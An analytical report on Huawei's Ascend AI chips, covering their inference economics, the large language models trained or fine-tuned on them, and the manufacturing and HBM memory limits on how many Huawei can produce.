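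Electricity is a small part of the cost of running these chips. Shan and colleagues put a B200's consumption at 2.17 kilowatts, including its share of the data centre's cooling and other equipment. At half a yuan per kilowatt-hour, that costs about 1 yuan an hour. If a 950DT needs about 1.5 kilowatts, like the chips in Huawei's older supernode, it uses nearly twice as much electricity as the B200 per yuan of revenue. The extra electricity costs very little compared with 118 yuan of revenue, but it matters where the grid's supply is limited.

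At $17.60 of revenue an hour, a $20,000 card would pay for itself in about seven weeks. Real returns must be much lower, because demand falls at night and the card's price doesn't include the network and servers around it or the cost of developing the model. Competitors may also force prices down. These factors reduce returns on Nvidia's cards too, though not necessarily in the same proportion.

Many Chinese companies can't legally buy a B200, and the American rule of November restricts their access to rented ones, so the 37% line doesn't decide whether they should use Ascend. If they would otherwise have to turn customers away, an Ascend card is worth running whenever it earns more than it costs. On DeepSeek's figures, the card easily meets this much lower threshold, provided the operator has a cache similar to DeepSeek's and enough customers.

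Zhong adds that each service moved to Ascend frees some of a company's most powerful chips for developing the next model. A company that follows this plan would still depend on Nvidia for training.

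## Which models have been trained on Ascend chips

Huawei said in September 2026 that developers had trained more than 40 models on Ascend chips, according to 量子位's *8192张昇腾训出285B大模型！权重开源，32页训练手册全公开* (2026). That count includes models of any size. 智东西's *国芯训国模，真交卷了* (2026) reports that very few flagship models with hundreds of billions of parameters have been pretrained entirely on Chinese chips and software. The best-documented recent example comes from China Telecom, a state-owned phone company. DeepSeek still seems to pretrain its models on Nvidia's chips.

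### What training adds to the work of inference

After each batch of text, the training program works backwards through the model's layers to calculate a gradient for every parameter, which gives the direction and strength of the change that would reduce the model's prediction error. Another part of the program, the optimizer, makes the changes. It usually keeps two running averages of past gradients for each parameter, plus a more precise copy of the parameter.

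With parameters and gradients stored in 16 bits and the optimizer's three numbers per parameter in 32, each parameter needs 16 bytes of memory. DeepSeek's V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, so it needs about 25.6 terabytes before the chips process any text, 32 times as much as the parameters alone take up in FP4. The chips must also store each layer's intermediate results until the backward pass reaches that layer, or recompute them.

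The chips also have to stay synchronized. They combine their gradients after every batch, so they all wait for the slowest one. If one fails, the whole run stops and restarts from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the parameters and the optimizer's state. At Meta's failure rate, a run on 8,192 chips would stop after about every six hours of training. It would lose a third of its time if each recovery took three hours, and 4% if each took 15 minutes.

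Small numerical errors also matter more in training, because they go into the parameters and every later step builds on them, whereas an error in inference spoils one answer at worst. China Telecom's engineers described one case in a livestream that 量子位 reported. Their trillion-parameter model predicted its training text better than their 285-billion-parameter model did, yet scored worse on tests. The cause was a difference of around 0.01 between the values computed by the training and inference software. The team had tolerated this difference in the smaller model. The scores returned to normal after the engineers went through the layers one by one and reduced the difference to less than 0.0000001.

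### From peak speed to training time

Engineers measure a run's efficiency by its model FLOPs utilization, or MFU, which is the share of the chips' peak arithmetic speed that goes into the model's own calculations. The rest is lost to communication, waiting, slow memory and repeated work. A rough formula for the length of a run is:

```
time = 6 × active parameters × tokens
       ÷ (chips × peak speed × MFU × share of time spent working)
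```

The six comes from two operations per parameter in the forward pass, a multiplication and an addition, and about four in the backward pass. In a mixture-of-experts model, the count includes only the parameters that a token uses.

The model card for *LongCat-2.0*, a model from the delivery company Meituan, gives about 48 billion active parameters and more than 35 trillion tokens, so training would take about 10²⁵ operations. At an MFU of 30%, 50,000 accelerators, each with a peak speed of 400 trillion operations per second (about half that of an Ascend 910C), would need 19 days without interruptions. If failures and restarts took up 40% of the time, they would need 32 days.

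An MFU of 30% is fairly normal. DeepSeek reported that pretraining V3 took about 2.66 million GPU-hours on Nvidia H800s. By the same formula, the chips ran at about 35% of their 16-bit peak, or half that share of their peak in FP8, the format DeepSeek used for much of the work. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, and the best published results for such models on Ascend, between 30% and 34%, are close to the 16-bit figure. Huawei's bigger handicap in training is the low peak speed of its chips.

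### Huawei's own Pangu models

Huawei has trained large models on Ascend chips for longer than any of its customers. In 2023 its researchers published PanGu-Σ, a model with more than a trillion parameters, which they had trained in about 100 days on 512 of the original Ascend 910 chips. They used only 329 billion tokens, around a hundredth of what a large model is trained on today.

Two papers from the spring of 2025 are more relevant. One describes Pangu Ultra, a model with 135 billion parameters that Huawei trained on 13.2 trillion tokens using 8,192 Ascend chips. Every token uses every parameter because the model isn't a mixture of experts, so the formula gives about 1.07 × 10²⁵ operations. That is slightly more than LongCat-2.0 needed a year later, although LongCat-2.0 has twelve times as many parameters. Huawei reported an MFU of over 50%.

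The second model, Pangu Ultra MoE, has 718 billion parameters and uses 39 billion per token. Huawei's engineers raised its MFU to 30% on about 6,000 chips. A lower figure than the first model's 50% is to be expected, because a mixture of experts needs far more communication for each useful multiplication than a dense model.

These were Huawei's own engineers, working on a design they had chosen for Huawei's chips. In July 2025, an anonymous group accused Huawei of copying a smaller Pangu model from Alibaba's Qwen, claiming that the two models' parameters were too similar to be a coincidence. Huawei denied this. If the Pangu model did start from Qwen's parameters, some of its training was done on Alibaba's hardware instead of Huawei's.

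### DeepSeek's difficulties in 2025

In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had tried and failed to train the successor to its R1 model on Ascend chips. According to the newspaper's sources, Chinese officials had encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei's chips. Huawei sent a team of engineers to DeepSeek's office, but they did not manage a successful training run. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Ascend for inference.

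The report listed unstable chips, slow links between them and inferior software as the general complaints about Ascend. These complaints are hard to reconcile with Huawei's success with Pangu a few months earlier, unless the main difficulty was moving an existing method to new hardware. DeepSeek trained in FP8, which the 910 generation doesn't support, and its code contained many kernels written by hand for Nvidia's chips.

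### Post-training V4-Pro in Shenzhen

The DeepSeek model that Feng reported on in June 2026 was V4-Pro. A team from Huawei and three Shenzhen institutions updated all of the model's parameters. The institutions were the Loop Area Institute, the Research Institute of Big Data and the local campus of Harbin Institute of Technology. DeepSeek is not listed as a partner. According to the Shenzhen government, the team used at least 1,000 Ascend 910C chips.

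*SLAI T-Rex* (2026), from a team at the Loop Area Institute, appears to describe the same project. When the team started from public training recipes, its MFU was 11.67%, and communication took up 52% of the chips' working time. The supernode's fast links kept the exchange of tokens between experts to about 8%. Most of the delay came from adding up partial results and passing data between groups of layers.

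The computation was also inefficient. The backward pass of V4's sparse attention took 17% of the computing time, more than any other kernel. While it ran, the chip's arithmetic units were busy less than a tenth of the time because the kernel spent the rest fetching scattered data. One training step also launched 206,503 kernels, more than half of which finished in under 20 microseconds, so the chip repeatedly incurred the overhead of starting a program that did very little work.

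The team split the attention layers among fewer chips, moved the optimizer's data to the servers' ordinary memory and merged many small kernels. They also built an AI agent, AuraKernel, to rewrite the slowest kernels. MFU rose to 34.22%, so the same machines did nearly three times as much work. The result is probably the best public evidence of how much speed a customer loses by running standard code on Ascend and how much a skilled team can recover.

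The researchers trained V4 for one narrow task, translating business problems such as delivery scheduling into mathematical programs that a solver can run. They continued its pretraining on texts about this subject, then fine-tuned it on about 10,000 examples with known answers. V4-Pro's average score on four tests of the skill rose from 70.2% to 77.3%. The researchers did not use reinforcement learning, the form of post-training in which a model learns from scores on its own answers. Fine-tuning on 10,000 examples also takes far less computation than pretraining, so the result shows that Ascend chips can hold and update a model of this size efficiently, but not that they could have produced V4-Pro from scratch.

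### Meituan's 50,000 accelerators

Meituan makes the largest claim. It trained LongCat-2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, from scratch and opened a preview on 24 April 2026, the day DeepSeek released V4. Insiders told GMT8Press that training had used between 50,000 and 60,000 domestic cards. TechRadar's *Chinese DoorDash rival smashes open source record with 1.6-trillion-parameter LLM* reports that Meituan later gave the number as more than 50,000.

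The company hasn't named the chipmaker, as The Decoder points out. Its model card mentions only "AI ASIC superpods", with no maker or number. Anyone can now download the parameters, but they don't show which chips were used to train the model.

Cunningham estimated that the run needed about 1.7 million accelerator-days, or 33 days on 50,000 chips, and judged Meituan's claim technically feasible and consistent with its other statements. Meituan had also said that each accelerator had less memory than an H800, which has 80 GB. Cunningham concluded that the chips could not be Ascend 910Cs, which have 128 GB, and were probably 910Bs, which have 64 GB, or similar chips from another maker.

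However, LongCat-2.0 more likely ran on 910Cs, with Meituan counting each die as an accelerator. A 910C consists of two dies, and software treats each die as a separate device with 64 GB of memory. The Shenzhen researchers also count this way when they list a "910C NPU" as having 64 GB. Meituan said that its superpods contain up to 48 machines, which matches Huawei's 384-chip supernode of 48 servers with eight 910Cs each. Huawei usually sells the 910B in ordinary servers that aren't linked into supernodes. If Meituan counted dies, its 50,000 accelerators would be about 25,000 chips, enough to fill 65 supernodes. Huawei had deployed more than 300 supernodes by September 2025, so it could have supplied that many.

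Other figures for the 910C have the same ambiguity. Huawei's "NPUs" and China Telecom's "cards" could be either chips or dies, and choosing the wrong one makes the count off by a factor of two.

Meituan's efficiency is less impressive than the size of its cluster. According to the model card, pretraining took "millions of accelerator-days", which implies at least two million. If each accelerator had a peak speed of 400 trillion operations per second, Meituan used at most about 15% of the cluster's capacity, counting time lost to failures as unused. An MFU of 30% with half the time lost would produce that 15%, as would a lower MFU with fewer interruptions.

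Meituan says the run had no rollbacks, meaning the engineers never had to go back to an earlier state and lose progress because training had gone wrong. That is a strong claim for a run of this length. xyzlabs, in *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs*, credits Meituan with cutting daily failures by more than 70% and raising MFU by half. Cunningham attributes the same two improvements to Huawei. Both improvements are reported without starting values, so readers can't tell from them how often the cluster failed.

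The finished model is good but not among the leaders. Meituan reports a score of 59.5% on SWE-bench Pro, a test of programming on real projects. That is slightly above GPT-5.5 and almost ten points below Claude Opus 4.8, and successors or rivals have since surpassed all three. Cunningham cites outside tests in which the model performs close to Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model.

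### China Telecom's Xing models

China Telecom has published much more about its methods. *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026) describes how the company's Xingchen AGI Lab pretrained a model with 285 billion parameters, 17 billion of them active, on 8,192 Ascend 910C cards. The lab released the model in late November as Xing4.1-Preview. It used MindSpore, Huawei's alternative to PyTorch, so both the chips and the framework were Chinese. According to Huawei, as reported in 第一财经's *中电信发布基于昇腾超节点训练千亿参数MoE大模型Xing4.1-Preview* (2026), the cards were in Atlas 900 A3 supernodes.

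The lab designed the model around the chip's weaknesses. The 910C multiplies matrices well but is slower at vector work and at reading memory. Every layer adds some vector work, such as rescaling numbers and choosing experts. The engineers compared a 60-layer model with a 45-layer model that had wider experts. The two had a similar number of parameters, but the 45-layer model did more of its work in large multiplications. They chose the 45-layer model, which trained about 10% faster.

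The lab also stopped dividing the layers among groups of chips. In a pipeline with four groups and eight batches in progress, the chips are idle 27% of the time while they wait for the first results to arrive and the last ones to finish. The lab instead stores each layer's parameters in pieces across chips in the same supernode and assembles them just before use. Only the combined gradients have to cross the slower links between supernodes. In a test on 1,024 accelerators, this shortened a training step from 36.4 seconds to 31.8.

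China Telecom also saved time in the optimizer it uses, Muon, which needs a whole table of gradients at once. In the simple version, every chip holding part of a table repeated the full calculation. Assigning each table to a single chip cut the step to 28.9 seconds.

Each of those steps processed 16 inputs of 262,144 tokens, or about 4.2 million tokens. At that rate, 1,024 accelerators would need about 80 days to process a trillion tokens, and 8,192 would need ten if speed rose in proportion. By the standard formula, the accelerators run at less than 4% of their peak speed, but the formula leaves out attention, which is a large part of the work with inputs this long, so true utilization is higher. Training on long inputs still evidently takes a lot of computing time. Developers usually use them for only a small part of the run, and Meituan used them for hundreds of billions of LongCat-2.0's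 35 trillion training tokens.

In the livestream, China Telecom's engineers also said that a 910C cluster at first delivered 60% of the performance of Nvidia chips with the same nominal computing power, and that tuning raised this to 93%. 量子位 doesn't say which model or test these numbers come from. The engineers also said that the cluster was available more than 96% of the time, compared with about 90% for Meta's Llama run, and that they had cut recovery time from three hours to minutes. But Meta used about 16,000 chips. Half as many chips should have about half as many faults and lose about 5% of the time, so if the 96% refers to 8,192 cards, Ascend did roughly as well as Nvidia. That would still be a big improvement on the chips DeepSeek reportedly gave up on in 2025.

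Xing4.1-Preview came third in both the agent and coding rankings that the Chinese benchmark SuperCLUE published in November. It scored 0.4 points below DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash in the agent ranking, but the leaders scored 96.6 out of 100, so that test can hardly separate the best models any more. Its coding score of 73.3 is more informative, and was ten points higher than that of an older version of V4 Flash.

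China Telecom is now training a trillion-parameter model on Ascend. Its earlier TeleChat3-MoE series already included models above that size, according to *TeleChat to Xing4*. In late November, the company broadcast the status of more than 8,000 cards live for three days, according to *China’s AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026). The engineers said that some data that had caused no trouble at 285 billion parameters caused sudden jumps in the larger model's error, so success at one size doesn't guarantee success at a larger one.

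### Smaller models and other makers' chips

In June, Shen wrote that none of China's top models were known to have been pretrained on domestic chips. The five models in that article are LongCat-2.0, V4-Pro, Zhipu's GLM-Image, ModelBest's BitCPM-CANN and EvoPhys-World. For V4-Pro, domestic chips were used only for the post-training described above.

Zhipu, a Beijing company also known as Z.ai, released the image generator GLM-Image in January 2026 and said it had trained the model entirely on Ascend servers with MindSpore. The model has about 16 billion parameters, but the nine billion that interpret the user's text started from an older Zhipu language model. The best-known test of Zhipu's later, much larger language models on Chinese chips used 100,000 of them to run GLM-5.3-Flash, not to train it.

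The "CANN" in BitCPM-CANN is Huawei's programming platform, and ModelBest specializes in models small enough for phones and laptops. EvoPhys-World probably ran on Moore Threads chips, in which case it is evidence for Chinese chips but not for Ascend. *Long-VITA* (2025), an older model for images, video and text, shows that code can also move from Ascend to GPUs. Its training program was written for Ascend first and transferred later.

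Chi and Xu report that ByteDance has finished pretraining its open Seed-OSS models on domestic chips to prepare for larger runs, but they don't name the chipmaker. Alibaba's Qwen team is training its next model on chips from T-Head, Alibaba's own chip company, according to a 第一财经 headline of 19 November. If that model does well, the first leading Chinese model pretrained without Nvidia chips may not have used Huawei's either.

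### DeepSeek's Nvidia chips and its plans for Ascend

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, which it could buy legally until October 2023. It is less clear which chips it has used since. The Information reported in December 2025 that DeepSeek was developing its next model on smuggled Blackwell chips, and Nvidia replied that it had seen no evidence of this. In February 2026 an unnamed US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on Blackwells, probably in Inner Mongolia. DeepSeek has confirmed neither report.

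According to Cunningham, Reuters also reported that DeepSeek used Ascend chips for some of V4's training, but nobody has said which phase. In the leaked transcript, Liang said DeepSeek was allocated about 16,000 Huawei accelerators. Cunningham calculates that these could handle the company's current inference and much of its post-training, and thinks it still keeps Nvidia's chips for its most important runs.

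In theory, those 16,000 accelerators could pretrain a large model too. If they are 910Cs, run at an MFU of 30% and work 60% of the time, they could do the 10²⁵ operations that LongCat-2.0 took in about seven weeks. But DeepSeek would have to stop serving customers on them, and Cunningham estimates that the final run is a fifth or less of all the computing that goes into a new model, because developers first have to test designs and data on smaller ones. Liang told the investors that DeepSeek's computing power was enough only for models on the order of ten billion parameters, TechNews 科技新報 (2026) reports. V4-Pro is more than a hundred times that size, so Liang presumably meant the parameters active for each token.

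Liang also called training on domestic chips a major priority and expected the first training chips from Huawei as early as the fourth quarter of 2026, according to The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*. These would presumably be 950DTs, which support the FP8 arithmetic that DeepSeek trains in. DeepSeek has also prepared the software. Each of its TileLang training kernels has had an Ascend version since September.

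In early September, however, Bloomberg's sources said that the 160,000 or more 950DTs DeepSeek plans for Inner Mongolia were mainly for inference, according to CBINEWS's *DeepSeek数据中心被曝将采购16万颗昇腾950DT芯片* (2026). According to another version of the Bloomberg report, in 快科技's *国产替代NVIDIA加速！DeepSeek要打造最大昇腾集群* (2026), DeepSeek does not currently intend to train on these chips at all, although Huawei designed them for that purpose. This is compatible with the earlier report if DeepSeek wants to train on Ascend eventually but needs the first deliveries to serve its customers. Either way, running more of its service on Ascend would free Nvidia chips for training.

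The site's planned capacity is about a gigawatt. At 1.5 kilowatts per chip, which is typical of Huawei's older supernodes, 160,000 chips would draw about 240 megawatts, so the site could power many more. 快科技 adds that Huawei may take more than a year to fill the order.

DeepSeek can already use some 950DTs, because it measured its live service on 128-chip machines on 1 December. Whether it owns them isn't public, and there is no report yet of chips arriving in Inner Mongolia. A cluster for foreign customers began operating in mid-November, and ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026) describes it as the first built on the 950DT.

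If DeepSeek decided to train on the new chips, it would need only some of the 160,000. Cunningham estimates that 50,000 950DTs could pretrain a model on the scale of Moonshot's Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, in about 49 days, or between 33 and 146 days depending on efficiency and failures. The 49-day estimate implies that each chip performs 113 trillion useful operations per second, a fifth of its 16-bit peak. Training in 8-bit precision (FP8) could shorten the run if it stayed accurate. The same number of Nvidia GB300s would take about five days.

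### Phases of training and the main published cases

| Phase | Main case | Accelerators | Source of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, all parameters active | Pangu Ultra, 135 billion | 8,192 Ascend | Huawei's paper |
| Pretraining, mixture of experts, by Huawei | Pangu Ultra MoE, 718 billion | About 6,000 Ascend | Huawei's paper |
| Pretraining, mixture of experts, by a customer | Xing4.1-Preview, 285 billion | 8,192 Ascend 910C | China Telecom's technical report |
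| Pretraining above a trillion parameters | LongCat-2.0, 1.6 trillion | More than 50,000, probably Ascend | Meituan, without naming the chip |
| Continued pretraining and fine-tuning | V4-Pro, 1.6 trillion | At least 1,000 Ascend 910C | Shenzhen government and the research team |

The developers or their partners supplied all of these figures. But separate teams report similar efficiency and had to solve the same problems with communication, vector computation and memory, so their accounts support one another. Pretraining on thousands of Ascend chips is therefore well established for models of several hundred billion parameters. PanGu-Σ, which has more than a trillion, was trained on too little text to establish this at that scale. The evidence there comes from LongCat-2.0 and China Telecom's work, from TeleChat3-MoE to its current run.

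Reinforcement learning at this scale is less well documented. China Telecom describes a system called TeleGym, in which the model attempts long tasks on one pool of devices while another pool updates its parameters. When new parameters arrive, an unfinished task pauses and then continues with them, so the work already done isn't lost. Most of the lab's published speed measurements are for pretraining and inference.

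Every run in the table whose chip is known used the 910 generation or an earlier one, in 16-bit arithmetic or something close to it. No developer has yet reported a large pretraining run on the 950DT.

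## What limits the number of Ascend chips

Huawei's supply of 950DT chips will partly determine how soon anyone trains a large model on them. Each chip needs logic dies, memory and a package that joins them, and manufacturers test the parts before and after assembly. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce about 1.5 million Ascend chips of all kinds in 2026, and considers high-bandwidth memory (HBM) the tightest limit for now.

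| Step | Chinese companies | Foreign equipment or parts | What export controls block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic dies | SMIC, possibly Huawei's own factories | Lithography machines from ASML | All EUV machines and the better DUV ones |
| Memory | CXMT, XMC | HBM from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron; tools for vertical connections from Lam Research, Applied Materials and Tokyo Electron | Foreign HBM and many of the tools for vertical connections |
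| Packaging | JCET, Tongfu, Huatian | Bonding machines from Besi and EV Group | Very little |
| Testing | Packaging companies and specialist test firms | Testers from Advantest and Teradyne | Unlicensed American sales to blacklisted companies |

### How SMIC prints fine circuits without EUV

SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, produces most of Huawei's logic dies. To form each layer of a circuit, a lithography machine shines light through a patterned mask onto a coated silicon wafer, and other machines etch the pattern into the material below. Shorter wavelengths can print finer patterns, and the most advanced machines use extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light at 13.5 nanometres. According to Heise's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology*, ASML is allowed to sell China only older machines that use deep-ultraviolet (DUV) light at 193 nanometres.

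Even a very good DUV machine can't print lines much closer together than about 76 nanometres in one exposure. SMIC's newest process in mass production, N+3, has metal lines 32.5 nanometres apart. According to Epoch AI, Huawei uses this process for the Ascend 950.

One solution is to split a dense pattern among several masks and expose the layer once with each, so that later lines fall between earlier ones. Heise reports that SMIC now apparently exposes a layer up to four times. The exposures must align to within a few nanometres, or neighbouring wires may touch.

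SMIC also has a method that needs fewer exposures. In *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) took apart a Huawei phone chip and worked out how SMIC had made its transistor fins, the thin ridges of silicon that carry current. SMIC prints lines 128 nanometres apart, coats both sides of each line with a thin film, and removes the original line. This leaves two lines of film in place of each original, spaced 64 nanometres apart, and repeating the process reduces the spacing to 32. SMIC then needs further exposures to cut the lines wherever the circuit has a gap.

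Both methods take more machine time and material, and each added step can introduce defects. If 99.5% of dies survived each step, 40 extra steps would ruin about 18% of them. A TechInsights analyst quoted by 3DTested expects "significant yield challenges" with N+3, which SMIC runs on equipment bought before 2022, along with some domestic tools.

SMIC still can't pack transistors as densely as the best foreign factories. Epoch AI puts SMIC's N+3 process at 113 million transistors per square millimetre, about half the 224 million of the TSMC process used for Nvidia's Rubin. Ahmad and Wagner rank N+3 level with TSMC's N6, an improved 7-nanometre process, and TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* places it well behind the 5-nanometre processes of TSMC and Samsung. SMIC's next process, N+4, should increase density by only about 20%.

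The difference in energy use is larger. In Ahmad and Wagner's comparison, Apple's low-power core did 20% more integer work on 1 watt than the fastest core in Huawei's phone chip did on 4.5 watts. Some of that difference comes from Apple's better core design, so the comparison overstates how far SMIC's process is behind.

### Die size and yield

Defects land more or less at random on a wafer, so a larger die is more likely to contain one. In the simplest model, the share of dies without a defect is:

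```
yield = e^(−defects per cm² × die area in cm²)
```

In a worked example from Epoch AI, 70% of Huawei's 137-square-millimetre phone dies are usable, which implies about 0.26 defects per square centimetre. The table applies this density to larger dies on a standard 300-millimetre wafer.

| Die | Area | Dies per wafer | Without defects | Good dies per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone chip | 137 mm² | 459 | 70% | 321 |
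| Ascend 950 compute die | 400 mm² | 143 | 35% | 51 |
| Ascend 910C die | 665 mm² | 80 | 18% | 14 |
| Near the maximum size | 800 mm² | 65 | 12% | 8 |

Both Ascend chips need two of these dies each, so a wafer yields enough for about 25 of the 950 but only seven of the 910C. The 70% is an assumption, since SMIC's yields are not public. Huawei can sell dies with a few faulty cores switched off. If the cores that can be switched off covered half of the 950's die, the share of usable dies would rise from 35% to about 59%.

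Even without that help, SMIC seems to have enough capacity. Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 includes 1.07 million 950s and 430,000 910Cs. Making them would take about 11,000 wafers a month at the yields in the table, assuming a fifth of the chips are lost in packaging. SemiAnalysis forecast that SMIC could process 60,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres and below in 2026, and 80,000 in 2027. If defects were twice as common, the 950s alone would need about 12,500 wafers a month, or about a fifth of the capacity forecast for 2026.

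But Huawei has to compete for that capacity. SMIC also makes Huawei's phone chips and supplies other AI chipmakers, including Cambricon, which wanted to produce 500,000 accelerators in 2026. Tom's Hardware points out that SMIC could give Cambricon more wafers only by changing its commitments to other important customers. Huawei is expanding its own factories and has launched a company, SiCarrier, to make chipmaking tools. According to The Decoder, SemiAnalysis expected that Huawei's factories could rival SMIC's capacity by 2026, though it is unclear how many of them can make advanced logic.

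### The dies Huawei obtained from TSMC

Until recently, Huawei had another source of wafers besides SMIC. In 2024 it got round US export controls by buying about $500 million of 7-nanometre wafers from TSMC through Sophgo, which Epoch AI describes as a shell company. A teardown later found TSMC dies in the 910C.

At an assumed price of $10,000 per wafer, Huawei received about 50,000 wafers, with room for four million dies of the 910C's size. If half worked, it had two million dies, enough for a million 910Cs. By Epoch AI's figures, Huawei packaged about 1.5 million working dies in late 2024 and 2025, and would have lost some more in failed packages. SMIC supplied some of these dies, so Huawei may still have had TSMC dies at the start of 2026. In 2025, SemiAnalysis expected the stock to run out within nine months. The 950 uses smaller dies, which makes sense for a company about to lose this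 supply.

### Where the memory comes from

To make HBM, a manufacturer grinds memory dies until they are a few hundredths of a millimetre thick, stacks eight or more of them, and connects them through tiny copper-filled holes. One bad die or connection can spoil the stack. SK Hynix took about 50% of worldwide HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33% and Micron 18%, according to Counterpoint figures cited in *华为、长鑫靠近先进存储核心地带，向三星、SK海力士发起挑战* (李, 2026).

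The US government restricted HBM exports to China in December 2024. Chinese companies had expected this and bought about 13 million 16-gigabyte stacks in the preceding months. Wccftech reports that Samsung supplied 11.4 million stacks.

Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80% of the stock, or 10.4 million stacks. The chips it produced in late 2024 and 2025 would have taken 7.6 million, counting those lost in failed packages. If each 910C uses eight stacks and a fifth of the packages fail, the remaining 2.8 million are enough for 280,000 910Cs. If Huawei got 70% of the stock instead, the remainder would be enough for only about 150,000.

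Most of these stacks are HBM2E, an older memory that doesn't fit the 950DT. Huawei says it designed the 950DT's memory itself, but a company can design memory without having a factory to make it. Downing (2026) notes in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* that Huawei has named no source and that no Chinese manufacturer yet produces HBM in volume. The 950DTs already in DeepSeek's service must therefore use Chinese memory from a small early production run, smuggled foreign memory, or a manufacturer's undisclosed output.

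Huawei may be trying to make its own memory. ChinaTechNews' *Leaving Apple, Intel, and Nvidia in the dust?* (2026) relays claims that Huawei is building and running memory factories in a joint venture with the state-controlled company SwaySure, as part of a network of at least 11 chip factories. Huawei denies this.

A paper that Huawei will present on 16 February 2027 at ISSCC, a leading chip conference, is a more certain sign of its plans. It describes a custom HBM with 4,096 data connections, twice as many as the HBM4 standard, according to *华为定制HBM方案曝光* (王, 2026). A wider interface lets slower memory deliver the same bandwidth. To supply the 1 terabyte per second required from each of the 950DT's four stacks, each connection must carry about 7.8 gigabits per second with the 1,024 connections of ordinary HBM3, but only about 2 with 4,096.

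The new design joins five whole wafers, so the manufacturer can't discard bad dies before stacking. If 90% of the dies on each wafer worked, only 59% of the stacks would work without spare circuits or repairs. 李 points out that ISSCC accepts only designs measured on real silicon, so Huawei has built at least a working sample. But the company has not announced mass production, and 王 found no confirmed link to the Ascend line.

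### How fast Chinese memory production can grow

CXMT, China's largest maker of DRAM (the ordinary working memory in computers and phones), is the most likely domestic source of memory. Its share of global DRAM revenue rose from 4% to 10% in the year to the second quarter of 2026. Ahmad and Wagner found CXMT's LPDDR5X phone memory in some versions of Huawei's 2025 phone chip, the Kirin 9030. It was about one generation behind the Samsung memory in other versions. So CXMT already sells Huawei the kind of modern memory that Epoch AI suspects is in the 950PR. Ma (2026) reports in *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* that CXMT began mass production of a newer generation, with more capacity per die, in September 2026.

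HBM is a much newer business for CXMT. Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis's forecast of how many wafers the company will devote to it.

| End of year | CXMT wafers for HBM per month | Share of CXMT's HBM assumed to go to Huawei that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 5,000 | Not given |
| 2026 | 30,000 | 75% |
| 2027 | 55,000 | 70% |
| 2028 | 100,000 | 65% |

Huawei's share of HBM falls because Cambricon, Alibaba and others need it too. Epoch AI assumes that XMC, a smaller company, makes a tenth as much HBM as CXMT and sells all of it to Huawei.

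The rate of 30,000 wafers applies only at the end of 2026, and Epoch AI assumes a wafer takes five months to become part of a finished chip. These two adjustments reduce its estimate of how many chips Huawei can make with domestic HBM in 2026 to about 240,000 950DTs, a quarter of what it would otherwise be. The estimate assumes the 96 GB version, which needs stacks of only eight dies. The same memory would be enough for 160,000 of the 144 GB version.

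Analysts expect CXMT to triple its DRAM capacity by 2030, and HBM's share of that capacity could grow from 9% to more than 30%. Together, these changes would raise CXMT's HBM capacity about tenfold from the end of 2026. Besides factory space, CXMT needs tools to etch and fill the holes that connect the dies, and many of these tools are under export controls. Its engineers still have to learn to build tall stacks with few failures. CXMT also has to give up some sales of ordinary memory, which is scarce and expensive, for every wafer it moves to HBM.

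### How Epoch AI gets to 1.5 million chips

Epoch AI estimates the number of chips that each source of memory could support, then adds them up.

| Chip | Source of memory | Chips in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | LPDDR or something similar, probably from CXMT | 750,000 |
| 910C | Samsung stacks left from the 2024 stock | 280,000 |
| 910C | More of that stock, saved because Huawei used smuggled HBM in 2025 | 150,000 |
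| 950DT | HBM from CXMT and XMC | 240,000 |
| 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 |

Half of the total comes from a Tom's Hardware report that Huawei planned to ship 750,000 950PRs, so that half reflects Huawei's target more than an independent estimate of its capacity. The smuggling figures are even weaker, because Epoch AI derived them from unusual jumps in the revenue of two distributors suspected of selling HBM to China. Epoch AI calls the result "highly speculative".

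The same method gives about 1.14 million chips without any smuggled memory and with 70% of the old stock instead of 80%. IDC counted 572,000 Huawei chips shipped in China in the first half of 2026, which would also come to about 1.14 million for the year if second-half shipments were the same. To reach 1.5 million, Huawei would have to ship about 60% more in the second half than in the first. That is possible, since the 950PR went on sale only in March and the 950DT arrived later.

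Other estimates are hard to compare because some count dies rather than finished chips. JP Morgan's figures, reported by 3DTested, count dies of about 700 square millimetres made in Chinese factories. The dies in its 2026 forecast would provide enough silicon for 700,000 to 740,000 Ascend 950s.

| Year | Estimate | Source and what it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | At most 200,000 | US export-control chief Jeffrey Kessler, in June 2025; AI chips |
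| 2025 | 600,000 to 650,000 | JP Morgan; large dies made in China |
| 2025 | 800,000 | Epoch AI; chips |
| 2026 | 800,000 to 850,000 | JP Morgan; large dies made in China |
| 2026 | 1.1 to 1.5 million | Epoch AI's median, and the lower case calculated above; chips |
| 2028 | About 1 million | Calculated from Epoch AI's model; chips with Chinese HBM only |
| 2030 | About 3 to 4.5 million | Calculated from Epoch AI's optimistic scenario; chips |

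The 2028 figure is lower than the 2026 figure because it leaves out imported, smuggled and non-HBM memory. The 2030 scenario assumes China can process two million DRAM wafers a month, well above the 1.4 million that some analysts expect, and it depends on guesses about the Ascend 980's specifications.

Huawei publishes no production figures. Epoch AI cites a Wall Street Journal report that the company expected to ship 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, and Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* carries an earlier Bloomberg report of a plan to roughly double output. Both reports fit Epoch AI's estimate, but like the 950PR figure, they describe what Huawei planned, so they support the estimate less strongly than actual production figures would.

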